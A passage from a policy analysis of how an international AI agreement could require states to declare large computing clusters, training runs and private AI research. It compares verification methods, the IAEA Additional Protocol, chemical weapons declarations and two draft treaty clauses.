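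Stoyanova argues that the clause can be read more broadly, as requiring states to regulate private actors, including through measures that prevent harm. In its commentary, the Council of Europe also expects governments that start with weak measures to strengthen them over time. Even on this reading, a government could protect people from a discriminatory hiring tool without knowing how many chips any company owns.

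A court would have trouble settling the disagreement from the negotiating record, because the positions governments took in the drafting group are confidential. The Council of Europe refused Stoyanova access to the preparatory documents. A court interpreting "every reasonable effort" in the Protocol could read what Mexico, Britain and others said about the phrase, but for this convention it would have only the published drafts and a commentary that disclaims any authority to interpret the treaty.

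### Who has joined

As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 20 states and the EU as signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. They include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel, all of which had threatened to stay out. China has not signed. The EU was the first to ratify, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

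The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so it does not count toward those three, which must still come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or Britain.

Three signatories have declared how they will treat private actors. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them. Ukraine will take other appropriate measures but does not specify any. The EU will apply the principles through the AI Act to companies that place AI systems on the European market, make them available there or use them there. The other 18 signatories can wait until they ratify to make their declarations.

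The negotiators weakened the duty on companies partly to attract the United States. The compromise won an American signature but has not led to ratification, and the United States may never be bound by the treaty. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* had warned that this might happen, because the US Senate seemed unlikely to approve any major new human rights treaty.

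### Stricter proposals

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, published a much stricter draft agreement. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation used to train AI models and check compliance by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them. The agreement would also ban research towards AI far more capable than people.

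A best-effort duty would not suit such a cap. If one company secretly trains a model above the limit, the harm the agreement is meant to prevent may follow, even if the company's government made an honest search. Governments would have to accept a firm duty to keep their companies below the cap, much as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare every plant above a threshold. The research ban would be harder to check, because a few people can work on a new training method without many chips.

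How much of this a country could check depends on technology that does not fully exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues published in Oxford in July 2025, compares several kinds of agreement.

| Example of an agreement | Checkable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| States pool resources for a shared AI project | Yes | Yes |
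| States share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| States detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| States regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| States regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A cap on training falls in the fourth row. Harack and colleagues think countries could check it within a few years by installing special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres. The countries would also need a shared data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted, where they could analyse the results without exposing trade secrets. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. But they also make the political assumption that governments will start soon and put in serious effort.

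### Checking a declared data centre

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, inspectors must establish both that companies used their declared compute as they said and that there is no large undeclared use. Undeclared use could be a secret project in a known data centre, or it could take place in a data centre that nobody has reported. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

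Suppose a company declares a cluster of 10,000 chips and reports that it spent March training one language model. Inspectors could repeat short stretches of the training on a small cluster that both sides trust. If the results match, the declared training probably produced the model. The inspectors could then use power meters to estimate how much computation the whole cluster performed in March. If the declared training accounts for only 70 per cent of that computation, the company would have to explain the rest.

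This is one of six methods in the paper. The others record activity inside the chips, intercept the data that chips exchange, or rely on people.

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | Shows the most about how the chips are used | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
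| Power meters and other sensors | Can be added to existing chips | Probably needs separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple and ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Depends on whether staff can lie undetected |
| Intelligence agencies | May need no cooperation from the other state | Other countries find it hard to confirm the findings |

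Baker and colleagues think a state could probably get round the first three methods until researchers make substantial progress on them, and they rate the effectiveness of the last three as unclear. Their comparison gives no probabilities for these judgements, and the paper has not been formally peer reviewed. The paper is therefore better evidence of what researchers should build than of what inspectors could rely on now.

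The hardware methods would also need national laws strong enough to make private owners accept foreign-approved devices in their data centres and keep them running. A government with that power could easily require owners to declare their chips, so it would have little reason to ask for a best-effort duty at known sites.

### Certifying governments

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed jurisdictional certification, under which an international organisation would set standards for how countries regulate their AI companies. It would certify countries that meet the standards, but not individual companies or models. Members could then refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries AI chips. The proposal draws on the example of bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how governments oversee their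 airlines.

Certification resembles a best-effort duty that specifies the effort required. Under the Protocol, a tribunal would have to decide whether a government needs a reporting law or only has to write letters. A certifying body could state in advance that a government must have such a law, fines high enough to matter to a large company, and enough inspectors to visit every large cluster once a year. It could check all three without first finding every developer.

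Suppose Ruritania, the IAEA's invented country, has a certificate, and journalists then find an unreported cluster there. Under a firm duty to declare, Ruritania would be in breach. Under certification, auditors would ask why its regulator had missed the cluster. Ruritania might lose its certificate if inspectors had ignored a large new power connection, but might keep it if the cluster's owner had forged records.

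Good laws don't prove that a country has no hidden clusters. A government can pass an audit with well-drafted laws and a busy regulator while its officials avoid looking at one favoured company. The penalty would affect countries unequally. A small country that imports its chips would suffer badly if it lost its certificate, but other members would hesitate to stop trading with the United States, which supplies many of those chips.

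### Finding compute that nobody has declared

Chip sales are a natural place to start because few companies design advanced AI chips, but sales totals are too coarse to reveal a hidden cluster. In a world total equivalent to about 20 million H100s, an error of 1 per cent would be 200,000 chips, as many as Colossus had. Inspectors would need records that follow each chip through resale, and would still miss chips that smugglers had kept out of those records.

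Electricity use is a good way to identify the largest sites. Colossus drew about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, a cluster that met the reporting threshold in Biden's order (roughly 100,000 H100s) would draw about 150 megawatts. The grid operator would know about a load that large, although a company with its own power station might avoid the grid.

A smaller cluster is easier to hide and can still matter. Five thousand H100s would draw about 7.5 megawatts, as much power as about 6,000 households. Running for 90 days at half their peak speed, they would perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations. That is almost twice the EU's threshold and close to the computation used to train the largest Chinese model released by October 2026. Such a site would be too small to fall under the data-centre bill in the US Congress, which starts at 25 megawatts, but the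 EU's energy reporting, which starts at 500 kilowatts, would cover it.

Satellite images can show new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but not what the chips inside are computing. A company could also put 5,000 chips in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as less robust supplements to their six methods. Harack and colleagues also think that a country observing from outside can see the broad shape of another's investment in chips and power, but cannot reliably tell what the other country is computing.

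Cloud providers' records help when a developer rents its chips and hides the work from its government, unless the provider is helping to hide it.

Whistleblowers could report any of these violations, including a secret project in a declared data centre, but their value depends heavily on how many people know. If each person on a project had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be 87 per cent with 200 people but only 18 per cent with 20. These figures are illustrative, and a company that chose its most loyal staff would face a lower risk of being reported. A small cluster is therefore harder to detect through whistleblowers as well as by satellite.

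No single method would reliably find a 5,000-chip cluster, but several might in combination. For example, a chip maker's records could show that a furniture company had bought 5,000 chips, and the grid operator could confirm that the company's warehouse had begun to use far more power. Officials could then visit the warehouse. This kind of search depends on the government wanting to find the cluster.

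### When a state and its companies hide a cluster together

Article 2.b was written for honest governments that lack information, but a dishonest government could use its wording as cover. Suppose Ruritania's defence ministry asks a private developer to train a secret AI system. Another ministry writes to every developer in the country, as it is required to do, and this developer replies that it has no cluster above the threshold. The second ministry files the reply, checks some patents and sends the international body a short declaration, so it appears to have made a reasonable effort.

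Under the Protocol's test, Ruritania would have had a firm duty all along, because the company was working on the state's behalf. But other countries could not rely on that duty until they proved the link between the company and the ministry. If states had a firm duty to declare all large clusters, whoever owned them, other countries would only have to find the cluster, although the duty would not help them find it.

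A government that wants to hide a site can use the same powers over companies that would help an honest search to obstruct inspectors. It can order a grid operator to keep quiet, classify the site as secret and prosecute an employee who talks. National whistleblower programmes would therefore be of little use without a safe way to report abroad, and Baker and colleagues consider how to protect whistleblowers from state suppression. Most of the remaining evidence would come from outside the country, for example from foreign chip makers' records and other countries' intelligence.

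China and the United States would have to vet any monitoring device together, because China would have good reason to distrust a reporting feature in a chip that an American company designed, and the United States would have equal reason to distrust a power meter that a Chinese state company installed and maintained. Even a meter that both countries trusted could measure power use only in the building where it was installed.

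A state that hides a cluster may refuse to cooperate once others become suspicious. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could make the refusal a violation, or presume that the refusing state has something to hide. A government that blocked a visit to a warehouse could then be in breach even if nobody learned what was inside. States with military secrets would resist such a rule unless it let them show some other way that the building held no large AI cluster.

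### Which state answers for a foreign-owned data centre

Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Ruritania and rents it to a Chinese developer. An AI agreement would have to specify which of the three governments declares the site, and existing rules differ. The Protocol's clause on private nuclear research covers work inside the state's own territory, so under that rule Ruritania would declare it. The American reporting rule proposed in 2024 covered clusters that American companies owned abroad, so the owner would have reported to the American government. The EU's approach depends on where the company will sell the model. Its declaration under the Council of Europe convention refers to AI in the European Union, so it would not obviously cover a model that a foreign company trained in Europe but released only elsewhere.

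Each government can also learn different things. Ruritania can enter the building, read the electricity meter and count the chips, but it may not know what the Chinese developer is training. The American government can order the owner's headquarters to hand over customer records, but it needs Ruritania's consent to inspect the building. The Chinese government can question the developer, which may be the only company involved that knows what the model can do.

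The host country is the most practical choice for a firm duty to declare the data centre's location, owner and size, because it controls access to the building. The owner's government could declare the same site separately, so the international body could compare the two entries. Such comparisons produce many false alarms in the chemical trade, where 70 per cent of the reports for 2023 did not match. Data centres should cause fewer, because there are far fewer of them and they don't move. The developer's government would be better placed to report the training run.

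If only the host country had to report, companies could move their chips to countries with weak regulators or to countries outside the agreement. The seabed tribunal had the same worry about sponsoring states "of convenience". A duty on the owner's government would cover some of these sites, but not a data centre whose owner and host both belonged to countries outside the agreement. If a developer from a member country rented that whole site, only the developer's government could be made to declare what the developer was training there.

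## What the seven cases show about duties and state leverage

The table compares the seven cases. Its third column describes the duty of whoever appears in the second.

| Case | Who owes the duty | Firm or best-effort | Trigger | Who checks | Penalty | Known coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting of Article 2.b | The state, to the IAEA | Best-effort | Private research on three sensitive subjects | The IAEA, selectively | Finding of non-compliance, possible report to the Security Council | Unknown |
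| National laws on private nuclear research | The researcher, to the government | Firm in Britain and the United States | The same research; in Britain, only with a foreign link | National regulators | Fines and prison | Unknown |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The state, to the OPCW | Firm | Output or use above a threshold | OPCW inspectors | Public list of late states; national laws punish companies | 5,502 declarable plants |
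| US rules for AI | Developers and cluster owners, to the Commerce Department | Firm until January 2025 | 10^26 operations, or a cluster of 10^20 operations a second | Commerce, with no planned inspections | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison | Major developers answered in 2024; no general federal rule now |
| EU AI Act | The developer, to the European Commission | Firm | 10^25 operations, for a model meant for the EU market | The Commission | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million; recall | Number of notified models not public |
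| China's filing system | The company offering the service, to the regulator | Firm | Launch of a public service | National and provincial officials | Warning or suspension | 1,245 services; no count of training runs |
| AI treaties (Council of Europe convention) | The state, to the other parties | Firm duty to act, by means it chooses | Risks from private AI | The parties themselves | None specified | Not in force; no compute declared |

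Governments that receive regular reports from private companies have nearly always made those reports compulsory. Britain and the United States require them even for private nuclear research, where their own treaty duty is lighter. A government with a lighter treaty duty can therefore still hold companies to a strict one. The lighter duty mainly affects what the government owes other countries when a company has told it nothing.

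The chemical convention is the only case in which outsiders can see how many governments comply. By the deadline for 2025, six governments had formally reported that they had nothing to declare (OPCW 2026). An AI agreement could require such a report from every member with nothing to declare, so a missing declaration would always count as late.

Seven cases cannot prove that firm duties produce fuller declarations. Tonnes of a chemical are much easier to count than research projects, so the chemical figures might look good under a lighter duty too. But the firm duties on companies mostly apply to things the company can measure or can't overlook, such as output, computation or the launch of a chatbot. The British and American rules on nuclear research are the exception, because they depend on what the researcher intends.

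### Two versions of an AI clause

An AI agreement could follow the Protocol and set different duties depending on how involved the state is. The ownership clause below does this, but extends the Protocol's test for research to clusters and training runs.

> 1. Each Party shall declare all large computing clusters, large training runs and listed AI research, anywhere in the world, that it funds, specifically authorises or controls, or that others carry out on its behalf.
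> 2. Each Party shall make every reasonable effort to declare all other large computing clusters, large training runs and listed AI research on its territory.

The object clause sets different duties for computing and research, whoever owns them.

> 1. Each Party shall declare every large computing cluster on its territory, whoever owns it.
> 2. Each Party shall declare every large training run by a developer based on its territory, or by a company that such a developer controls, wherever the computation takes place.
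> 3. If one owner's smaller clusters on a Party's territory together exceed the limit for a large cluster, the Party shall declare their number and combined capacity.
> 4. Each Party shall make every reasonable effort to declare listed AI research on its territory, whoever carries it out, and shall describe the steps it took to find it.

An annex would define the terms. For illustration, suppose a large cluster has a capacity above 10^20 operations a second (about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips) and a large training run uses more than 10^26 operations. A smaller cluster counts towards the combined total if it has at least a tenth of a large cluster's capacity. Listed research means work on training a model of a given ability with much less computation.

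The rule on combined capacity adapts one of the Protocol's rules on uranium. Under the text in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, a state reports each place that holds more than ten tonnes of certain uranium. It also adds up smaller stores of more than one tonne each and reports the total if it exceeds ten tonnes. Similarly, the combined-capacity rule would bring a company with eight sites of 20,000 chips each under the object clause, but not a company with twenty sites of 9,000 chips each, because all twenty are below the lower limit.

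The limits could change without a new treaty. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the papers the American government sent to the Senate with its Protocol, explains that the IAEA's board can amend the Protocol's lists of nuclear activities and equipment on the advice of a group of experts. Amendments take effect four months later. An AI body with the same power could lower its limits when developers learned to train strong models on fewer chips.

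### A training run in the company's own data centre

Suppose an American company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in its own data centre in Ohio, using only its own money. Under the ownership clause, the United States must make its best effort to declare both the cluster and the run. If the company says nothing and officials have made a reasonable search, the government has met its duty.

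If a federal agency then pays for 5 per cent of the run, the duty to declare it becomes firm, because the Protocol's test sets no minimum for state funding. The chips and the model's abilities stay the same. Officials and companies would have a reason to argue about small grants and shared contracts, which are a poor guide to how dangerous the model might be.

Under the object clause, the United States must declare the cluster and the run in either case. Chemical declarations already work this way.

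### A rented cluster abroad

Suppose the same company rents a cluster in Ruritania for its next run. The Protocol's best-effort duty covers only research inside the state, while its firm duty also covers research abroad. In one of the IAEA's sample entries, Ruritania declares a study of nuclear waste in neighbouring Uratopia because a Ruritanian government agency takes part. If a private Ruritanian company had taken part on its own account, Ruritania would not have had to declare the study.

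The ownership clause has the same gap. The United States would have no duty regarding the company's run abroad, while Ruritania would have to make its best effort to declare it. But Ruritania might know only that an American customer had rented the machines.

Under the object clause, Ruritania must declare the cluster and the United States must declare the run. If the American declaration gives the cluster's location, the international body can compare the two declarations. A run with no matching cluster, or a large cluster with no declared users, would give it a reason to ask questions.

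A foreign branch is legally part of the American company, but a subsidiary formed under Ruritanian law is a separate company. Without the words "a company that such a developer controls", the developer might avoid the American duty by carrying out the run through a subsidiary.

### An unpublished algorithm

Suppose five employees of the company find a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, test it on 500 chips, and tell nobody outside the company. Both clauses require only a best effort in this case, and a government would probably miss the discovery unless the company chose to report it.

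The IAEA's two questions about a project's application would not narrow the search much, because much of the research at a frontier developer is directly useful for training large models. The object clause limits the subject to large savings in computation, but researchers often can't know how much computation their work will save until they finish it.

Even a short description could help competitors. If a company declared that it expected to cut its training computation by 90%, its rivals would learn that such a saving was possible, and perhaps which team to recruit from.

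The information would still be useful for setting the limits. With the new method, the company could repeat its run of 2 × 10^26 operations with 2 × 10^25, well below the limit for a large run. Unless the international body heard about the method, its experts would not know that the limit had become too high.

The test also shows a fault in the object clause. If the five researchers worked in a government laboratory, the ownership clause would impose a firm duty, but the object clause would require only a best effort. A government has no good reason to miss work in its own laboratory. The object clause should therefore keep a firm duty for research that the state pays for or runs, and require only a best effort for the rest.

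### How much compute a lighter duty could miss

The ownership clause would leave much uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that a group of countries has 100 units of AI compute, of which 80 are private and 20 belong to governments. Governments declare all 20 of their units, and companies report 70 per cent of the private units, or 56. The declarations then cover 76 units and miss 24. If a frontier training run needs ten units, the missing compute is enough for two hidden runs.

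The missing amount is 80 × (1 − r), where r is the share of private compute that companies report. The table gives the results for four reporting rates. The last column shows the results if a better training method reduces a frontier run from ten units to two.

| Private compute reported | Units undeclared | Possible hidden runs of 10 units | Possible hidden runs of 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24 | 2 | 12 |
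| 80% | 16 | 1 | 8 |
| 90% | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 95% | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Companies would have to report more than 87.5 per cent of their compute to rule out a single hidden run of ten units. The companies' share of all compute matters as much as their reporting rate. In 2019, companies owned less than 40 per cent of the supercomputer capacity that researchers had recorded. At that share, a reporting rate of 70 per cent would have left fewer than 12 units undeclared, enough for one hidden run.

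The reporting rates are invented, but if the 100 units represented all the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, roughly 20 million H100s, the 24 missing units would be 4.8 million chips. That would be enough for 48 clusters at the object clause's limit of 100,000 chips each.

The calculation also assumes that someone can use the missing chips together. If 24 companies each failed to report one unit, none of them could carry out a ten-unit run alone. The danger therefore depends heavily on which companies fail to report.

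### Why the missing reports would not be random

If companies forgot to report at random, a company with a dangerous project would be as likely to appear in the declarations as any other. At a reporting rate of 70 per cent, the international body would have a 70 per cent chance of seeing it.

Suppose instead that one company uses ten of the 80 private units for a run it wants to hide. The company reports nothing, while the owners of the other 70 units report 56 of them, or 80 per cent. The overall rate is still 70 per cent, but the body now has no chance of finding the run in the declarations. The body could not tell from the total alone which of the two situations it faced.

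Companies have reasons to hide their most important runs in particular. Reporting one might lead to limits on the model, reveal a lead over competitors, or expose illegally obtained chips. Baker and colleagues argue that competition gives even well-meaning companies a reason to neglect national security risks, and that malicious ones may care little about unenforced rules.

Some companies would fail to report for innocent reasons, which would lower the reporting rate even though they weren't hiding a frontier model. Large developers are too well known to deny that they exist, but they could report their famous clusters accurately and leave out one internal run. A count of reporting companies would not reveal that omission.

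The chemical inspections suggest that omissions from declarations were innocent mistakes. More than half of the inspections led to recommended additions to the declaration, but none left inspectors uncertain whether the plant was complying. However, the OPCW chose those plants from the declarations, so the results provide little evidence about undeclared plants.

### The powers a government would need

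A government needs five kinds of leverage over private AI companies. The table lists them in the order officials would normally use them.

| Power | For a best-effort duty on research | For a firm duty on clusters and runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the company | Search public sources and follow up leads | Identify every large site, for example from chip sales and power connections |
| 2. Compel a report | Probably a law that requires answers to questions | A law that requires owners and developers to come forward |
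| 3. Check the report | Compare it with patents, job advertisements and published papers | Enter the site, count chips and examine records of their use |
| 4. Punish falsehood | Penalties high enough that officials can rely on a "no" | Penalties high enough to outweigh the value of a hidden run |
| 5. Reach assets abroad | Little, because the duty covers only research at home | Power over the parent company, and cooperation from the host country |

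Trade rules like the Protocol's might help states find the owners of chips. A state must report exports of listed nuclear equipment every quarter, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm what arrived. Under the eCFR rules, a US importer then has 30 days to confirm the shipment to the Commerce Department. If AI chips were on a similar list, Ruritania might learn from an exporter's report about a buyer that had told it nothing. Export reports would miss chips made and used in the same country, so the United States and China would also need records of domestic sales.

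A government can also reverse the order of the first two steps by passing a law that makes companies identify themselves, then searching mainly for those that have broken it. The American nuclear rules also require companies to answer follow-up questions. Under *Compliance review*, a section of those rules, a company has 30 days to answer a request for information and must fully explain why if it can't. A similar rule for AI would stop officials from treating a company's silence as the end of a reasonable effort.

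Someone independent should check the answers. Under the standard safeguards agreement of 1971, when the IAEA decides how often to inspect a state, it considers how effective the state's own accounting system is and how independent the companies running nuclear sites are of that system. An AI body could likewise inspect more often in a country whose regulator relied on developers' own figures.

The monitoring hardware that would make such inspections more reliable does not fully exist, but the agreement could provide for it in advance. The Protocol did this for wide-area environmental sampling, a search for traces of nuclear work across a region. States agreed to allow it once the IAEA's board had approved the method and its procedures. *The Negotiation of the Model Additional Protocol* records that Belgium objected to a binding rule whose full implications nobody yet knew. The United States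 replied that treaties commonly provide for future possibilities. In 2002, five years after the Protocol was adopted, the board had still not considered any procedures for the method. To avoid a similar delay, an AI agreement could set a date by which members must decide on monitoring hardware.

Penalties have to reflect the chance of being caught. If officials have a one-in-five chance of discovering a hidden run by a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, a fine of 3 per cent of turnover, or $300 million, becomes an expected fine of $60 million. That is less than 1 per cent of the estimated cost of the hardware in xAI's Colossus cluster. Under the American law used in 2024, the expected fine would be $2,000. Prison for managers or the loss of a large market would deter a rich company better. The penalty for silence should also match the penalty for a false answer, because otherwise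 a company with something to hide would do better not to reply.

Assets abroad are hardest to reach when the host country is outside the agreement, but the developer's government can still demand records from the parent company and punish it at home. If the parent company is also outside the agreement, members' only leverage is to offer or withhold things it wants from them, such as customers, chips or investment.

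### The case for a lighter duty

Supporters of a lighter duty could argue that more countries would accept it. In the nuclear talks, the best-effort clause on private research helped defeat demands for a general exception for national law. A firm AI duty would require governments to take new powers over some of their richest companies, and many governments might refuse.

But countries also care whether their competitors accept the same duties. Colin Powell, then Secretary of State, told the president in the 2002 papers that American acceptance of safeguards had been critical to persuading countries such as Germany and Japan to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It showed them that they would not be at a commercial disadvantage. Smaller countries might accept a firm AI duty on the same terms. Baker and colleagues add that chip companies also have a reason to cooperate, since good checks on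 how buyers use exported chips could replace some bans on sales to whole countries.

The American precedent also shows how much a powerful state may leave undeclared. The United States alone decides what to exclude from its Protocol on national security grounds, and the 2002 papers are explicit that it will have undeclared nuclear activities. If an AI agreement contained the same exclusion, a government could leave out a company's cluster because the armed forces used part of it. Either clause could then fail to cover some of the world's most important AI compute.

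A best-effort duty could also start sooner, since a government could begin with letters and public searches while its parliament debated a law. But a lighter duty does not guarantee a quick start. The United States signed its Protocol, which contained both kinds of duty, in June 1998, and the first company reports were not due until 1 December 2008, ten and a half years later. An AI agreement with firm duties could avoid some of this delay by starting with the few known developers, whom Commerce surveyed within three months in 2024.

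Constitutional limits are a better argument for leniency about inspections than about declarations. The Protocol is stricter about declaring a private centrifuge factory than about admitting inspectors. An AI agreement could treat data centres the same way, requiring the government to declare a cluster's location and capacity but still allowing the courts to decide whether inspectors may enter.

The risk to trade secrets depends more on what companies must disclose (a training method or a number of chips) than on how firm the duty is. Baker and colleagues warn that intrusive checks could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power, and they recommend limiting the checks to large-scale computing.

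Inspecting AI developers would need special care. Before a nuclear inspection, an American company may cover sensitive equipment, put away papers and log off its computers. Inspectors at a centrifuge workshop can still look at the machines. In a data centre, though, logging off the computers could hide the activity the inspectors had come to check, so they would need a way to confirm what the chips had done without reading the company's code.

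The main objection to the ownership clause is that it would apply the lighter duty to most of the activity the agreement is about. The Protocol can work despite some missing reports on private enrichment research because firm duties apply once a company makes listed equipment or uses uranium. Under the ownership clause, a private AI project could grow from an idea to the largest training run in the world without coming under a firm duty. The object clause would impose a firm duty as soon as the cluster or the run passed the limit.

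### Whether states would avoid licensing AI

If an AI agreement combined the ownership clause with the IAEA's interpretation that licensing counts as state involvement, critics could reasonably worry that governments would choose not to license AI in order to keep the lighter duty.

Suppose ten companies each carry out one large training run a year inside Ruritania. Ruritania introduces licences, and nine of the companies get one. The tenth trains its model secretly. The firm duty applies to the nine licensed runs, which the government can list from its own files. Ruritania never authorised the secret run, so it still only has to make its best effort to declare it.

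Without licences, Ruritania would have to make a best effort to declare all ten runs. It would still have to declare any run it knew about, because a government that withheld information it already had could hardly claim to have made every reasonable effort. An honest government would therefore gain little by refusing to license AI, and it would lose an easy way to learn about the nine runs.

A dishonest government would gain more from having no licensing system, because it could claim that a favoured company never told it about a training run. A licence would prove that officials knew. Lawyers could answer that deliberately choosing not to regulate is itself a failure of effort, but they would have to prove the government's motive or persuade a tribunal that licensing was a reasonable step.

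Governments have a stronger incentive to limit licensing when runs take place abroad. Under the ownership clause, Ruritania has no duty for an unlicensed private run in another country. If its licensing law covered its companies' foreign runs, it would have a firm duty for them. A government might well license only domestic training for that reason.

The nuclear record offers little support for the worry. Australia kept its permit system and was still the first country to bring an Additional Protocol into force, and the British regulator interprets state involvement broadly even though this makes more of its duties firm. But both governments had controlled nuclear work for decades before the Protocol existed. Most governments have not yet decided whether to license frontier AI, so a treaty could influence them more. Domestic politics may matter even more than a treaty. The Trump administration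 ruled out licensing in its June 2026 order on AI testing, although it had no treaty duties to avoid.

Avoiding licences would also make inspections harder. *The Negotiation of the Model Additional Protocol* notes that in most countries people can expect less privacy in an activity the more the state regulates it. A company that has accepted a licence with inspection terms has less ground to object to inspections than one that has never dealt with a regulator.

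The drafters could remove most of the incentive by stating that a licence does not by itself count as state involvement. Governments would still have to declare the licensed projects they knew about. Under the object clause, whether a licence counts as state involvement would matter only for research, because governments would have a firm duty to declare clusters and training runs whether or not they had licensed them.
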